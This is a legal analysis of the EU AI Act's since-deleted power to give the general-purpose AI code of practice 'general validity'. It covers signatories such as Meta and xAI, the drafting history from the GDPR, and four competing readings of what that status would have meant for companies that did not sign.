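# The EU AI Act's power to give the general-purpose AI code of practice general validity

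## The code of practice and the companies that did not sign it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 August 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI. Until 27 July 2026, one sentence in its Article 56(6) allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to approve a code of practice for general-purpose AI models and give it "a general validity within the Union". The sentence still appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, an online copy that runs the old and new wording together. The Parliament and the Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, deleted it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because they did not think the power strictly necessary. The Commission appears never to have used it.

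The power would have mattered most to companies that did not sign the code, which is voluntary. Most of the best-known Western developers have signed, but Meta has refused, Elon Musk's xAI has signed only one of the three chapters, and the Commission's list of signatories includes none of the leading Chinese developers. The Act did not define "general validity", so it was open to dispute whether the Commission could have changed anything for these companies by granting it.

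### The models and the duties

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are clear examples. EU law treats these models separately from the systems that companies build on them, such as chatbots or tools for sorting job applications. Chapter V of the Act, which includes Article 56, covers the models.

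The duties in that chapter fall on the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, "whether for payment or free of charge". The duties apply wherever the provider is based, as long as it places the model on the EU market. Both points matter for the non-signatories, because the most prominent of them are based outside the EU and several have given models away for download.

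Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting the opt-outs that rightsholders attach to their works. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

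Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risks of the most capable models. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives two examples, a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and a loss of control over the model itself. Nobody can measure such risks directly before a model exists, so the lawmakers used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the code, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) is presumed to have the capabilities that give rise to systemic risk. Only a few companies have such models.

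Those companies have the duties in Article 55 as well as those in Article 53. Under Article 55, they must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks they find, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

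The duties in the AI Act apply to providers whether or not they sign the code. Meta, which did not sign, has the same duties under Article 53 as Google, which did, for any general-purpose model it places on the EU market. Article 55 also applies to both companies if the model carries systemic risk. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, but other providers have to find another way to show it.

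### What the code contains and who wrote it

The AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but gives little detail on which tests to run, how often to run them, or which results are bad enough to withhold a model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is meant to supply that detail. Under Article 56, the code was supposed to cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including how to keep documentation up to date and how to identify and manage systemic risks.

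The code has three chapters. European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes them as follows:

- The Transparency chapter comes with a Model Documentation Form, on which a provider can record the information that Article 53 requires.
- The Copyright chapter offers practical ways to meet the duty to have a copyright policy.
- The Safety and Security chapter sets out practices for managing systemic risk, and is relevant only to the few providers that Article 55 covers.

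A provider whose models pose no systemic risk can therefore sign the first two chapters without the third. It may also sign the third, in which case the Commission expects it to specify which of its models will follow that chapter.

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission responsible for AI, and legal references to it are references to the Commission. The work began in July 2024 and involved over 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders' groups and the member states. By the Commission's count, it included three rounds of consultation, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. AI companies therefore had a say in the text, but they were one group among several and did not lead the drafting.

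After the code was published, the European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, assessed it and found it adequate. Since then, signatories have been able to rely on it to demonstrate compliance. The Commission has said it will focus on checking whether these companies keep to the code. There is no deadline for signing, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office is to review the code at least every two years. If the text changes, it will invite signatories to sign the updated version, which their earlier signatures do not automatically cover.

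It helps to set this beside two other instruments of EU law, because the argument about general validity turns on the differences.

An implementing act is a binding measure in which the Commission sets uniform conditions for applying an EU law. It may not amend or supplement that law. In a typical case, Article 60 of the Act allows companies to test certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions if they first draw up a testing plan, and the Commission is to specify the plan's contents by implementing act.

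A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, and whose reference the Commission then publishes in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. One example is EN 71-1, which covers the mechanical and physical properties of toys. Toymakers do not have to use it, but those that do gain a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume their toys meet the legal safety requirements that the standard covers until someone shows otherwise.

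The code of practice is not binding, and recital 41 of the European Union's 2026 amendment confirms that codes of this kind do not bring a presumption of conformity. The deleted power was odd because the Commission would have used a binding instrument, the implementing act, to approve a document that companies were free not to sign.

### The signatories

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission announced the first signatures. Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. The Commission's signatory page later listed 28 names, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. The latest available version lists 21, again plus xAI.

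| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Absent from the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers |

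Eight names disappeared between the two versions: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta is the only new name. The Commission gives no explanation on its page. The eight may have withdrawn, or they may have turned out not to be providers of general-purpose AI models. The second seems more likely for firms this little known, but that is a guess. No leading developer has left, so the drop from 28 to 21 is poor evidence that support for the code is crumbling.

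The count of 21 signatories may also overstate how many companies follow the Safety and Security chapter, because a provider without systemic-risk models can leave that chapter out.

### The companies that stayed out

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code came out. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reports that he also complained in the post that the code created legal uncertainties for model developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta had already criticised the Commission's work on general-purpose AI as stifling innovation, as Kroet (2025) noted in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*.

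The second complaint is the more important one here. The European Commission rejects it, maintaining in its questions and answers that the code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones. This is formally right, since nobody has to sign, but it doesn't fully answer Kaplan. For example, Article 55 requires an adequate level of cybersecurity, while the sixth commitment in the Safety and Security chapter consists of particular measures, which the Commission itself acknowledged some signatories would need time to put in place. A company can accept the duty and still believe that the measures go beyond it.

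As long as signing is optional, a company that thinks the code goes beyond the Act can decline to sign and make its case another way. That would have been harder if the Commission had given the code general validity and that phrase, on its broadest reading, meant that the code applied to everyone. Kaplan's complaint would then have become the legal question of whether the Commission could hold Meta to measures that lawmakers had not written into the Act.

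In 2026 Meta did sign a separate code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content. The European Commission lists Meta as a signatory alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. That code covers the marking and labelling of AI output, under a different article of the Act.

xAI's position is more unusual. It signed the Safety and Security chapter, which is relevant to the fewest providers, and turned down the two chapters written for all of them. According to TechInformed, it accused the rest of the code of "overreach", the same charge that Meta made. The consequence is that xAI is a signatory for one set of duties and a non-signatory for another. It can use the code to show how it manages systemic risk, but on transparency and copyright the European Commission expects it to demonstrate compliance through "alternative adequate means". A company's standing under the code has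 to be read chapter by chapter.

TechInformed observed in 2025 that the first list of signatories included no Chinese company, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are all missing from the latest one. None of the three seems to have given a public reason. This is not enough evidence to say that they refused, because a provider can sign at any time and their silence could have several explanations. The AI Act's duties still bind them for any model they place on the EU market.

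### The timetable

Lawmakers wanted the code ready by 2 May 2025, three months before providers' duties began. It came ten weeks late, which left providers 23 days to read it and decide whether to sign. If no code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have adopted common rules under Article 56(9).

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that providers place on the market from that date. For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. It also promised that if a company had signed the code but not yet carried out every commitment, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and work with it towards full compliance.

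That year ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict access to the market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The power to give the code general validity had ended six days before 2 August, so the Commission never held both that power and the power to fine at once. Even if it had approved the code by implementing act in the first year, it could not have fined a non-signatory while the provision was still law.

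The AI Office began enforcement quickly. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that it sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, thinks the requests show that the AI Office expects companies to have already signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way.

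Providers of general-purpose AI models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. The 2026 amendment did not change any of these dates. Its postponements, to December 2027 and August 2028, apply to high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric tools and AI safety components in regulated products.

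## What the provision said and where it came from

Article 56(6) originally contained two procedures for judging a code of practice. One obliged the AI Office and the AI Board to publish an assessment of whether the code was adequate. The other allowed the Commission to approve the code and give it general validity. The Act did not explain how the two procedures were related. When the Commission endorsed the code in August 2025, law firms gave conflicting accounts of what it had done. The confusion goes back to a few weeks of closed negotiations at the end of 2023.

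### The text phrase by phrase

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice* reproduces the article's original wording, as lawmakers adopted it in 2024. The first subparagraph used "shall" throughout to require the AI Office and the Board to monitor whether participants were achieving the code's objectives, assess whether the code covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and publish their assessment of its adequacy.

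The second subparagraph allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union". The Commission had to use the examination procedure, in which a committee of member states votes on the draft act.

The two procedures differed mainly in the role of the member states. In the adequacy assessment, their representatives on the Board gave a view on the code, while for an implementing act, their representatives on a committee would have voted on a measure with legal force.

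Because Article 56 said that the Commission "may" approve a code, the Commission was free to do nothing. The article set no deadline for deciding on approval and no procedure for providers or the Board to request a decision.

Under the sentence, a single act would both approve a code and give it general validity. It is unclear whether the Commission could have approved a code without giving it general validity. It is also unclear whether it could have approved only part of a code, since the sentence mentioned only "a code of practice". Partial approval became a practical question once xAI signed just one of the code's three chapters.

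The provision set no criteria for approval. It did not expressly require a positive adequacy assessment, although the Commission would hardly have approved a code that its own AI Office had just found inadequate. Nor did it require any level of support among providers, so on the wording alone, the Commission could have given general validity to a code that no company had signed. The text also did not specify how long general validity would last or what would happen to it when the code changed.

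### Recital 117 and the codes on AI-generated content

The recitals of an EU law set out its reasons. They can help a court interpret an article, but they cannot create rules. Recital 117, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 117* (2024), is the one that deals with general validity. It calls codes of practice "a central tool" for compliance and repeats the phrase about general validity without defining it.

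Under the recital, the Commission may approve a code "or, alternatively," provide common rules of its own if no code is ready in time or the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The lawmakers seem to have pictured a choice between endorsing a good code and writing rules to replace a bad or missing one. General validity therefore seems to have been meant for a code that was drafted successfully, but the recital doesn't explain what effect it would have.

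Under the last sentence of the recital, providers should be able to show compliance through alternative adequate means if codes or harmonised standards are unavailable, "or they choose not to rely on those". The sentence makes no exception for a code with general validity. This is some evidence that approval was not meant to remove that choice, but it is weak because the sentence covers all codes and standards, and the drafters may not have had a code with general validity in mind.

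Article 50(7) gave the Commission a similar power over codes on detecting and labelling AI-generated content, such as the one Meta signed in 2026. The Commission could adopt implementing acts to approve these codes "in accordance with the procedure laid down in Article 56(6)", and could set common rules if it found a code inadequate. But Article 50(7) did not mention general validity. The lawmakers may have assumed that approval under Article 56(6) always gave a code general validity, or they may have borrowed only the procedure, in which case the Commission could have approved a labelling code without making it generally valid.

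### How codes of practice entered the Act

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose AI models. The Council and the Parliament each added some after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their positions appear in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Council's presidency sent to the member states' ambassadors on 28 November 2023. The Council wanted to regulate general-purpose AI systems and let the Commission adjust the requirements by implementing act. The Parliament wanted the law itself to set requirements for "foundation models", as general-purpose AI models were then called. Neither proposed codes of practice for these models.

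Negotiators added the codes to the Act during the trilogues, the closed negotiations in which the Parliament and the Council settle a final text with the Commission's help. These meetings have no public record, so the evidence for where the idea originated comes from leaks and drafts. Both suggest that it came from France, Germany and Italy.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a "non-paper", a position paper without official status. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that they wanted codes of conduct instead of prescriptive obligations, with no sanctions at first. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) added that the codes were to cover an interim period. The governments objected to "untested norms" for foundation models. Technology's Legal Edge (2023), a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, explained that they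 preferred to regulate how people apply AI rather than the technology itself. They also wanted developers to publish model cards, which are short documents describing a model's capabilities and limits.

"Mandatory self-regulation" sounds like a contradiction, because a company that must follow rules isn't regulating itself in the usual sense. The final Act keeps both elements by making it optional to sign the code but requiring companies to have some adequate way of complying.

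On 19 November 2023 the Commission circulated a compromise that sorted models into tiers and introduced codes of practice for those with systemic risk. Agence Europe, a news service that covers the EU institutions, reported during the final trilogue that the provisional deal on foundation models was close to this proposal. It described the proposal as an attempt to reconcile the Spanish presidency's plan for stricter rules on high-impact models with the three countries' wish for codes in place of rules. The three countries therefore probably had some influence, but the compromise kept the legal duties they had wanted codes to replace and made codes a way to meet them.

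### From a presumption of conformity to general validity

The presidency's note of 28 November contained a full draft of the article on codes. Its provision on approval was clearer than the one that became law and did not mention general validity.

Article E(8) of that draft let the Commission approve a code by implementing act when it considered that the code "contributes to the proper application of this Regulation". Following an approved code would have given a provider a presumption of conformity, the same benefit that harmonised standards bring. The articles on providers' duties referred to a code "approved by the Commission in accordance with Article E(8)", so "approved" could only mean approved by implementing act.

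The final trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December 2023, and officials spent January on technical work. The result was the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a compromise text of 26 January. It differed from the November draft in several ways that matter here:

- The Commission could now give a code "a general validity within the Union" as well as approve it.
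- The requirement that the Commission consider the code a contribution to the proper application of the Act had gone.
- Following a code no longer brought a presumption of conformity, which the text now reserved for harmonised standards.
- The AI Office and the Board had a separate duty to assess whether codes were adequate and publish the result.
- The articles on providers' duties still mentioned "an approved code of practice", but without the reference to Article E(8).

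The negotiators may have given approved codes general validity to compensate for the loss of the presumption of conformity. The timing fits, but no public document confirms this, and they may equally have made the two changes for unrelated reasons.

The January text also shows signs of haste. One article still allowed providers to rely on codes "within the meaning of Article E", although Article E had become Article 52e. According to the summary at the front, the AI Office "can formally approve" codes, but the text itself gave that power to the Commission. The duty to monitor the code's objectives appeared in two consecutive sentences, and the repetition remained in the final Act.

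After that the wording barely changed. *Article 52e* (2024), a copy of the version that the ambassadors endorsed on 2 February, has the same sentence on general validity. The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. The January text had said that the Commission could "decide to approve" a code. The final version shortened this to "approve" and changed "implementing acts" to the singular.

### The wording borrowed from the GDPR

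The phrase "general validity within the Union" came from Article 40(9) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which the Parliament and the Council adopted in 2016. The GDPR encourages associations of companies to draw up codes of conduct on how their members handle personal data, and lets the Commission give some of these codes general validity.

| | GDPR, Article 40(9) | AI Act, former Article 56(6) |
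|---|---|---|
| Discretion | The Commission "may" act | The Commission "may" act |
| Instrument | "by way of implementing acts" | "by way of an implementing act" |
| Decision | "decide that the approved code of conduct" has "general validity within the Union" | "approve a code of practice and give it a general validity within the Union" |
| Procedure | Examination procedure | Examination procedure |
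| Earlier step | A data protection authority approves the code, after an opinion from the European Data Protection Board | The AI Office and the Board assess the code's adequacy |

The January 2024 draft was even closer to the GDPR's wording, since it also used the plural "implementing acts" and the verb "decide". The shared reference to the examination procedure is weak evidence of borrowing, because that wording is standard in EU laws. The phrase "general validity within the Union" is far more distinctive, and it is hard to believe that the drafters arrived at it independently.

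The provision was copied from the GDPR, except that a single act of the Commission was to both approve the code and give it general validity. Under the GDPR, a national data protection authority approves a code, and the Commission can then decide that the approved code has general validity.

The first subparagraph of Article 56(6) seems to be modelled on a different law, the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Article 45 of that law requires the Commission and a board of national regulators to assess codes of conduct, "regularly monitor and evaluate the achievement of their objectives" and publish their conclusions. The AI Act uses the same phrase about objectives. But the Digital Services Act does not provide for the Commission to then approve such a code by implementing act. The drafters of Article 56(6) therefore appear to have put procedures from two laws side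 by side without a sentence to connect them.

### What counted as an "approved" code

The missing connection matters because Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which remain in force, refer to "an approved code of practice" without specifying who approves it. Both articles allow providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. Providers who neither adhere to an approved code nor comply with a harmonised standard must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance.

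If a positive adequacy assessment was enough, the code has been approved since 1 August 2025. If approval required an implementing act, no code has ever been approved. On a strict reading, Google and OpenAI would then have had the same duty as Meta to demonstrate alternative means of compliance, even though they had signed the code.

The wording suggests that "approve" referred to approval by implementing act. The word appeared only in the second subparagraph of Article 56(6), while the first referred to assessing adequacy. Recital 117 and Article 50(7) also used "approve" for what the Commission could do by implementing act. The drafting history supports this reading, because the November 2023 draft explicitly tied the word to an implementing act. The negotiators may have removed this link on purpose, but the later text still contained a stray "Article E", so the deletion was not necessarily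 deliberate.

The argument that a positive adequacy assessment is enough to give a code its basic effect rests mainly on the structure of the legislation. Under both the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, a code can have its ordinary effect without an implementing act. Under the GDPR, for example, companies can use an approved code as evidence of compliance even if the Commission never gives it general validity. If the AI Act followed the same pattern, a positive assessment would give a code this modest effect, and an implementing act, which involves a vote by member states, would be necessary only for the greater effect of general validity. The alternative, that a code has no effect until the Commission gives it general validity, is harder to make sense of because a positive result in the compulsory adequacy assessment would then achieve very little.

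One weakness in the GDPR comparison is that the AI Act departs from the GDPR's wording here by moving the word "approve" into the Commission's implementing act. Anyone who relies on the GDPR has to treat that change as careless drafting. That is plausible given the state of the January text, but it still means arguing that the lawmakers meant something other than what they wrote.

The Commission changed its position. Its early questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, stated that approval by implementing act would give a code general validity, and that following the code would then count as "a means to demonstrate compliance". On that view, signatories could not have used the code for its main purpose, demonstrating compliance, until the Commission adopted an implementing act. General validity would have meant only that the code worked as intended.

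The Commission took the other view in guidelines it published on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code. It told providers that, even without an implementing act, they could demonstrate compliance by adhering to a code that the AI Office and the Board had assessed as adequate.

The Commission does not seem to have explained the change, but timing may have been the reason. Providers' duties began on 2 August, and there was hardly time to put a draft implementing act through a committee of member states. If the Commission had kept to its earlier view, companies would have signed a code they could not yet rely on.

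The adequacy reading is now the stronger one. It matches what the Commission has done since July 2025, and the other reading would leave no way for any code to be approved, because the power to approve codes by implementing act is gone. No court has had to decide between the two readings. Signatories have little reason to bring a case, since the Commission's reading lets them use the code they signed.

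### The assessments of 1 August 2025

On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the Board published their adequacy assessments of the code, which had twelve commitments. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a summary from a civil society project on digital policy, the Commission found that the code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), an entry in a database of digital regulation, records that the Board reached the same conclusion.

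The Commission checked more than whether each obligation had a matching commitment. CADE reports that it found the code's objectives clear and counted the Model Documentation Form and the appendices on types of risk among the code's practical tools. It also acknowledged that the code has no formal key performance indicators, which are measurable targets that would show whether a signatory is achieving what it promised. The second draft, of December 2024, had included such indicators.

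This gap did not make the code inadequate. Article 56(4) calls for key performance indicators only "as appropriate", and the Commission considered the code's reporting commitments sufficient for the time being, especially those on systemic risk. Still, the AI Office and the Board have to monitor whether the code achieves its objectives, which is harder without agreed measures. The opinion did not rule out a new assessment of the code's adequacy.

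Law firms described this step in different ways. Baker McKenzie (2025) called it the code's "formal approval". Latham & Watkins went further and wrote that the code "has general validity" through its endorsement. But in July, before the assessments, Technology's Legal Edge (2025) had said to expect an implementing act "conferring general validity across the EU".

Latham & Watkins was almost certainly wrong about general validity. Whatever "approved" meant in Articles 53(4) and 55(2), only an implementing act under the second subparagraph of Article 56(6) could give a code general validity. Even a favourable opinion under the first subparagraph could not do so.

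The European Commission does not seem to have adopted the implementing act that Technology's Legal Edge expected. When it announced in August 2025 that signatories could rely on the code, it based this on its own endorsement and the Board's. A Portuguese government page, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, lists approval of a code under Article 56 among the optional measures that the Commission "may" adopt, and does not indicate that it had done so. The list is weak evidence because it gives no adoption dates for any implementing act, including the compulsory ones. The absence of any announcement is stronger evidence, because the code was closely watched and a decision to give it general validity would have mattered to every company that had refused to sign.

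## What general validity could have meant for a non-signatory

The Act left general validity undefined, and the explanations that lawyers and officials offered ranged from a formality to binding rules for the whole industry. There are four main readings, which differ in what would have followed if the Commission had approved the code by implementing act:

- Recognition: the code becomes an accepted means of proving compliance throughout the Union. Providers who adhere to it can rely on it, and the legal position of everyone else stays the same.
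- Presumption of conformity: the authorities must assume that a provider who follows the code complies with the Act, until someone shows otherwise. Other providers may still prove compliance in their own way.
- Exclusive yardstick: every provider, signatory or not, can prove compliance only by reference to the code. Following the code is not a duty in itself, but no other evidence of compliance counts.
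- Direct obligation: the code's commitments bind every provider as law. Breaking a commitment is an infringement, even if the provider meets its duties under Articles 53 and 55 in some other way.

An exclusive yardstick and a direct obligation would often have had the same result, because a company that could prove compliance only through the code would in practice have had to follow it. The two would have differed wherever the code went further than the Act. In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers argued that the third draft of the code did this in several places. For example, it asked developers to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawler that collected protected content had complied with robots.txt, the file in which website owners state what crawlers may visit. Ebers found no such obligation in the Act. If he was right,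 a company that ignored this measure would have broken the law under a direct obligation but not under an exclusive yardstick, because the Act contained no corresponding duty with which it had to prove compliance.

### One company under each reading

An imaginary American developer has a model with systemic risk and has not signed the code's Safety and Security chapter. Before each release, a team of employees who did not build the model spends several weeks trying to make it misbehave, and the company documents the results. It hires no outside evaluators because it does not want to give them early access to the model.

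Now suppose the Commission had given general validity to a code that required outside evaluation, as the third draft did. According to Ebers, that draft would have made providers obtain external assessments of systemic risk before placing a model on the market, whereas Article 55 requires adversarial testing but not external assessment. The company's in-house tests might therefore have satisfied the Act but not the code.

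| Reading | What the company must do | What it may still argue | Who carries the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Meet Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so | Its in-house testing is adequate | The company |
| Presumption of conformity | The same | The same | The company, although the Commission would carry it for a provider that follows the code |
| Exclusive yardstick | Meet Article 55 and prove it by the code's measures, including outside evaluation | Its testing amounts to what the code describes, or the implementing act is unlawful | The company |
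| Direct obligation | Hire outside evaluators | It did hire them, or the implementing act is unlawful | The Commission |

The non-signatory company's position would have been the same whether general validity meant recognition or a presumption of conformity. The presumption would have helped competitors who followed the code, but it would have taken nothing away from the company. If the code had become the exclusive yardstick, the company would have been badly hurt, because its weeks of in-house testing would have counted as evidence only if it could bring them within the code's terms.

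The harshest reading, in which the commitments are binding in themselves, puts the burden of proof on the Commission. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) put it on non-signatories by requiring them to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance, but under this reading there would be no alternative means to demonstrate. The Commission would be accusing the company of breaking a rule, which an authority normally has to prove, though it would only have to show that the company had hired nobody.

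### Recognition

The best evidence for the recognition reading comes from the European Commission's early questions and answers, which equated general validity with the code becoming a means to demonstrate compliance. In the late 2024 version, the Commission added that providers that did not want to use the code could demonstrate compliance in other ways. By 29 March 2025, it had expanded this answer to rule out a presumption of conformity. It also expected providers that took another route to adopt measures that were "adequate, effective, and proportionate", which might include reporting to the AI Office.

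The Commission expressly rejected the reading that general validity would create a presumption of conformity. It also implicitly rejected the other two readings, because the code could be neither the only standard for judging compliance nor directly binding if other ways to comply stayed open.

It also softened its account of what the code would mean for signatories. In late 2024 it wrote that the AI Office "can enforce adherence to the Code". About four months later, it wrote that the AI Office may take a provider's adherence into account when monitoring compliance with the Act. The change is small, but it makes it harder to argue that general validity would have directly obliged non-signatories to follow the code. If the AI Office could not simply enforce the code against companies that had promised to follow it, it is hard to see how the Office could have done so against companies that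 had not.

The Commission's online questions and answers are not law, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, could have disagreed with them. The Commission also changed its mind in July 2025 about whether signatories needed an implementing act before they could rely on the code. But its view deserves more weight than an official opinion usually does, because the Commission would have drafted the implementing act and could have added a sentence confirming that non-signatories remained free to comply in other ways.

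Others used the term in the same mild sense. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, the Portuguese government's page, describes the purpose of general validity as "to demonstrate compliance by providers". Latham & Watkins took the status to mean that the code was "one option" for demonstrating compliance, though the firm was almost certainly wrong that the code had acquired general validity in August 2025. This is only weak evidence of what lawmakers intended, but it suggests that practitioners did not see general validity as a threat to non-signatories.

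On the recognition reading, general validity would add very little, and the member states would apparently have voted to give signatories something they already had. Since July 2025, the Commission has accepted that a positive adequacy assessment is enough for signatories to rely on the code. In 2026 it took the same position on the separate code for AI-generated content, explaining that the assessments by the Commission and the AI Board would establish whether companies could rely on that code to demonstrate compliance. It mentioned that it "may also" approve a code and give it general validity, but did not explain what companies would gain from this.

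An implementing act might have been harder to withdraw than the 2025 assessment, which was an opinion. According to MediaLaws' commentary *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the code does not bind the Commission's interpretation of the Act. A company could therefore follow the Safety and Security chapter carefully and still find that the AI Office took a stricter view of Article 55. An implementing act is binding, so the Commission would probably have had to keep accepting the code as a means of proving compliance until it repealed or amended that act through the committee of member states. This would have given signatories some security but made no difference to non-signatories.

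### A presumption of conformity

Ebers wrote in April 2025 that once the Commission had adopted the code through an implementing act, compliance with it would create a presumption of conformity, much as compliance with a harmonised standard does. Companies could in theory still show by other means that they comply with the Act.

A presumption of conformity differs from a mere means of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a signatory has carried out every test in the code, and the AI Office suspects that the tests missed a serious risk but cannot show it. With a presumption, the doubt is resolved in the company's favour, whereas without one the AI Office can still decide that the company's evidence of compliance, though good, is not enough.

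The text of the Act does not support Ebers here. He relied on the second sentences of Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which give the presumption of conformity only to providers who comply with European harmonised standards. The first sentence of each provision lets providers "rely on" codes of practice to demonstrate compliance. The Commission had also rejected a presumption at least ten days before his article came out.

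Other lawyers make a similar claim without requiring an implementing act. MediaLaws attributes a "presumption of compliance" to adherence alone. In *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article on the choices the Act left to the AI Office, Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025) wrote that signatories could use their adherence as a presumption of conformity once the AI Office had found the code adequate. These accounts have the same problem with the wording. If they were right, general validity would also need some further effect, because signatories would already have had the presumption before the Commission approved the code.

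The mistake is understandable, because the two effects look much alike in routine supervision. In either case, the regulator starts by checking the signatory's paperwork for gaps. Even if Ebers had been right, a non-signatory's duties would have been the same, and the imaginary developer could still have defended its in-house testing.

### The code as the only yardstick

Recognition does not explain what general validity could have added to a positive adequacy assessment. The case for an exclusive yardstick starts from this problem and has four steps.

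1. Lawmakers put two procedures into Article 56(6) and made the second more demanding, with a binding act and a vote by member states. Courts prefer to give every provision some effect, so general validity must have added something to the adequacy assessment.
2. A positive assessment already allowed signatories to use the code to demonstrate compliance. General validity cannot have added that.
3. The Act did not turn a code with general validity into a different kind of instrument. It gave the code neither a presumption of conformity nor binding force, so the code remained a tool for demonstrating compliance.
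4. The only thing left to change about such a tool was whether providers could use others. General validity must therefore have ruled the others out, for signatories and non-signatories alike.

This argument makes good sense of the word "general". It also explains why lawmakers would have wanted the member states to vote, since closing off every other way to comply is a much bigger step than finding a code adequate. On this reading, the Commission should have waited until experience had shown that the code worked and that no adequate alternative had emerged. Otherwise it would have been refusing to consider methods that met the Act's requirements. There was no such experience in August 2025, when the code was three weeks old.

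The first step relies on the preference for giving every provision some effect, which assumes that the drafters chose their words with care. That assumption is unusually weak for Article 56(6), which set out the same monitoring duty twice in a row. If lawmakers repeated themselves there, they may also have created a second procedure that largely duplicated the first.

The argument's final step also has a gap, because it works only if general validity had no effect left to add except exclusivity. An implementing act could also have bound the Commission to accept the code as proof, as described above, though that would have been a more modest addition.

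Articles 53(4) and 55(2) are the most direct objection to the argument that general validity would have made the code the only measure of compliance. They expressly let a provider that does not adhere to "an approved code of practice" comply by alternative adequate means, which would not have been possible if the code were the only measure. The strength of this objection depends on what "approved" means, which is still disputed.

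If a code counted as approved only after an implementing act, the objection defeats the argument. The same act would have approved the code and given it general validity, so the articles would have been written for exactly the case in which a provider declined to sign a generally valid code. They would have required that provider to use alternative means. The second step of the argument would also fail, because signatories could not have relied on the code after a positive assessment alone. General validity would then have had the obvious purpose of making the code usable.

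If a positive adequacy assessment is enough for approval, as now seems more likely, the argument is still possible but weaker. It depends on reading Articles 53(4) and 55(2) as covering only ordinary codes, not one to which the Commission had given general validity. Neither article contains that exception, and nor does recital 117, which lets providers choose not to rely on codes. A generally valid code would almost certainly have passed the adequacy assessment too, so it would still have been "an approved code" in the ordinary sense of the words. The argument also has a constitutional problem, because an implementing act may not amend the law it implements.

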